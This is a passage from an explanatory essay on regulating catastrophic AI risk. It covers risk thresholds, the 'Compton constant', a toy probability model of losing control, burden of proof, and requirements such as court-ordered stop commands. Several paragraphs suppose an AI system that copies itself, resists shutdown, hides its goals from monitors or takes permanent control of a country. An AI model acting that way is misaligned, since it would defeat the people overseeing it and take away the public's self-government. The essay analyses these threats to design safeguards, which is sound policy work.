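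Suppose a regulator allows a one-in-100,000 yearly chance of an AI disaster that kills a million people. Suppose also that experts estimate this chance at one in 1,000, with present safeguards, for a model that can copy itself onto other computers and resist shutdown. The developer would treat that ability as a threshold. Before using a model that had it, the developer would need safeguards that reduce the risk a hundredfold.

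The physicist Max Tegmark wants companies to directly calculate the probability of losing control of AI. He calls this probability the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton, who considered whether the first atomic bomb test might ignite the atmosphere. Tegmark's own calculation gave a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose a threat, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. He hopes that a standard method shared by several companies would create political pressure for safety. The analogy with Compton is limited because physicists could calculate how nuclei react, but no comparable theory predicts what a superintelligent system would do.

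### Can anyone estimate the probability?

Experience cannot confirm that the risk is as low as 10⁻⁵ a year. By the rule of three, doing so would take 300,000 years without a catastrophe, with the systems unchanged throughout. Any estimate therefore has to come from a model of how control might be lost.

In a simple invented model, losing control requires three failures. An AI system pursues a harmful goal (10% a year), monitoring misses it (20%) and nobody manages to shut the system down (5%). Multiplying these probabilities gives a 0.1% chance of losing control each year. If each figure could be three times too high or too low, the result could range from 0.004% to 2.7%. The failures may also be linked, because a system that hides its goals from monitors would probably prepare for a shutdown too.

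EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, replies to such objections that simple models can still be predictive and can distinguish measures that affect the outcome from those that don't. This is right for comparing measures. In the invented example, if the failures are independent, halving the chance that a shutdown fails halves the total, whatever the other two numbers are. But the model can't show that a developer has met a limit of 10⁻⁵, since every value in its range is above that limit and the range is a guess.

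The effect of uncertainty also depends on who bears the burden of proof. Under the railway rules, the builder has to show that the risk is low, so an unknown risk is a reason to withhold approval even if nobody can show that it is high. Applying this to every imaginable danger would stop almost all new technology. A sensible regulator would require such proof only where specialists can describe a plausible route to catastrophe, as many can for loss of control.

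A regulator could act without a precise figure by borrowing from STRMTG's risk matrix, which can treat even a rare event as unacceptable if it would be fatal and passengers could not avoid it. Similarly, the regulator could refuse any system that might escape control unless several independent people can stop it. The regulator would still have to judge whether those people could stop a system more capable than they are.

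### Harms that no death rate records

An AI system could take permanent control of a country without killing anyone. Suppose it runs the courts, the police and the economy, cures most diseases, and never lets anyone change the government again. Fewer people die each year than before, so the system passes MEM. It also passes GAME if the comparison covers only deaths and injuries.

Adjusting for quality of life doesn't necessarily help. Suppose people value each year under this regime at a tenth of a year of their present lives. Under Bostrom's simplest model, 1,400 such years are worth 140 present ones, still more than the 40 that people have left. By that measure, creating the regime would be worth even a 70% chance of killing everyone first. Many people would reject that trade because they care about governing themselves and about whether their grandchildren could undo the decision.

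Some smaller harms are missing from mortality tables too. If officials rely on AI advice until none of them can do the work without it, the government could lose the ability to change course without anyone dying. People might also stop trusting genuine evidence because convincing fakes are everywhere. Regulators could measure parts of these changes, for example by testing whether officials can still work during an AI outage, but any conversion into deaths would be arbitrary.

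Such harms need requirements of their own. A law could require that a court can order an AI system to stop, that people outside the company can carry out the order, and that essential services can continue without the system. Regular drills could test all three. The remote stop command in the French road rules is already such a requirement, because it applies no matter how low a system's estimated accident rate is.
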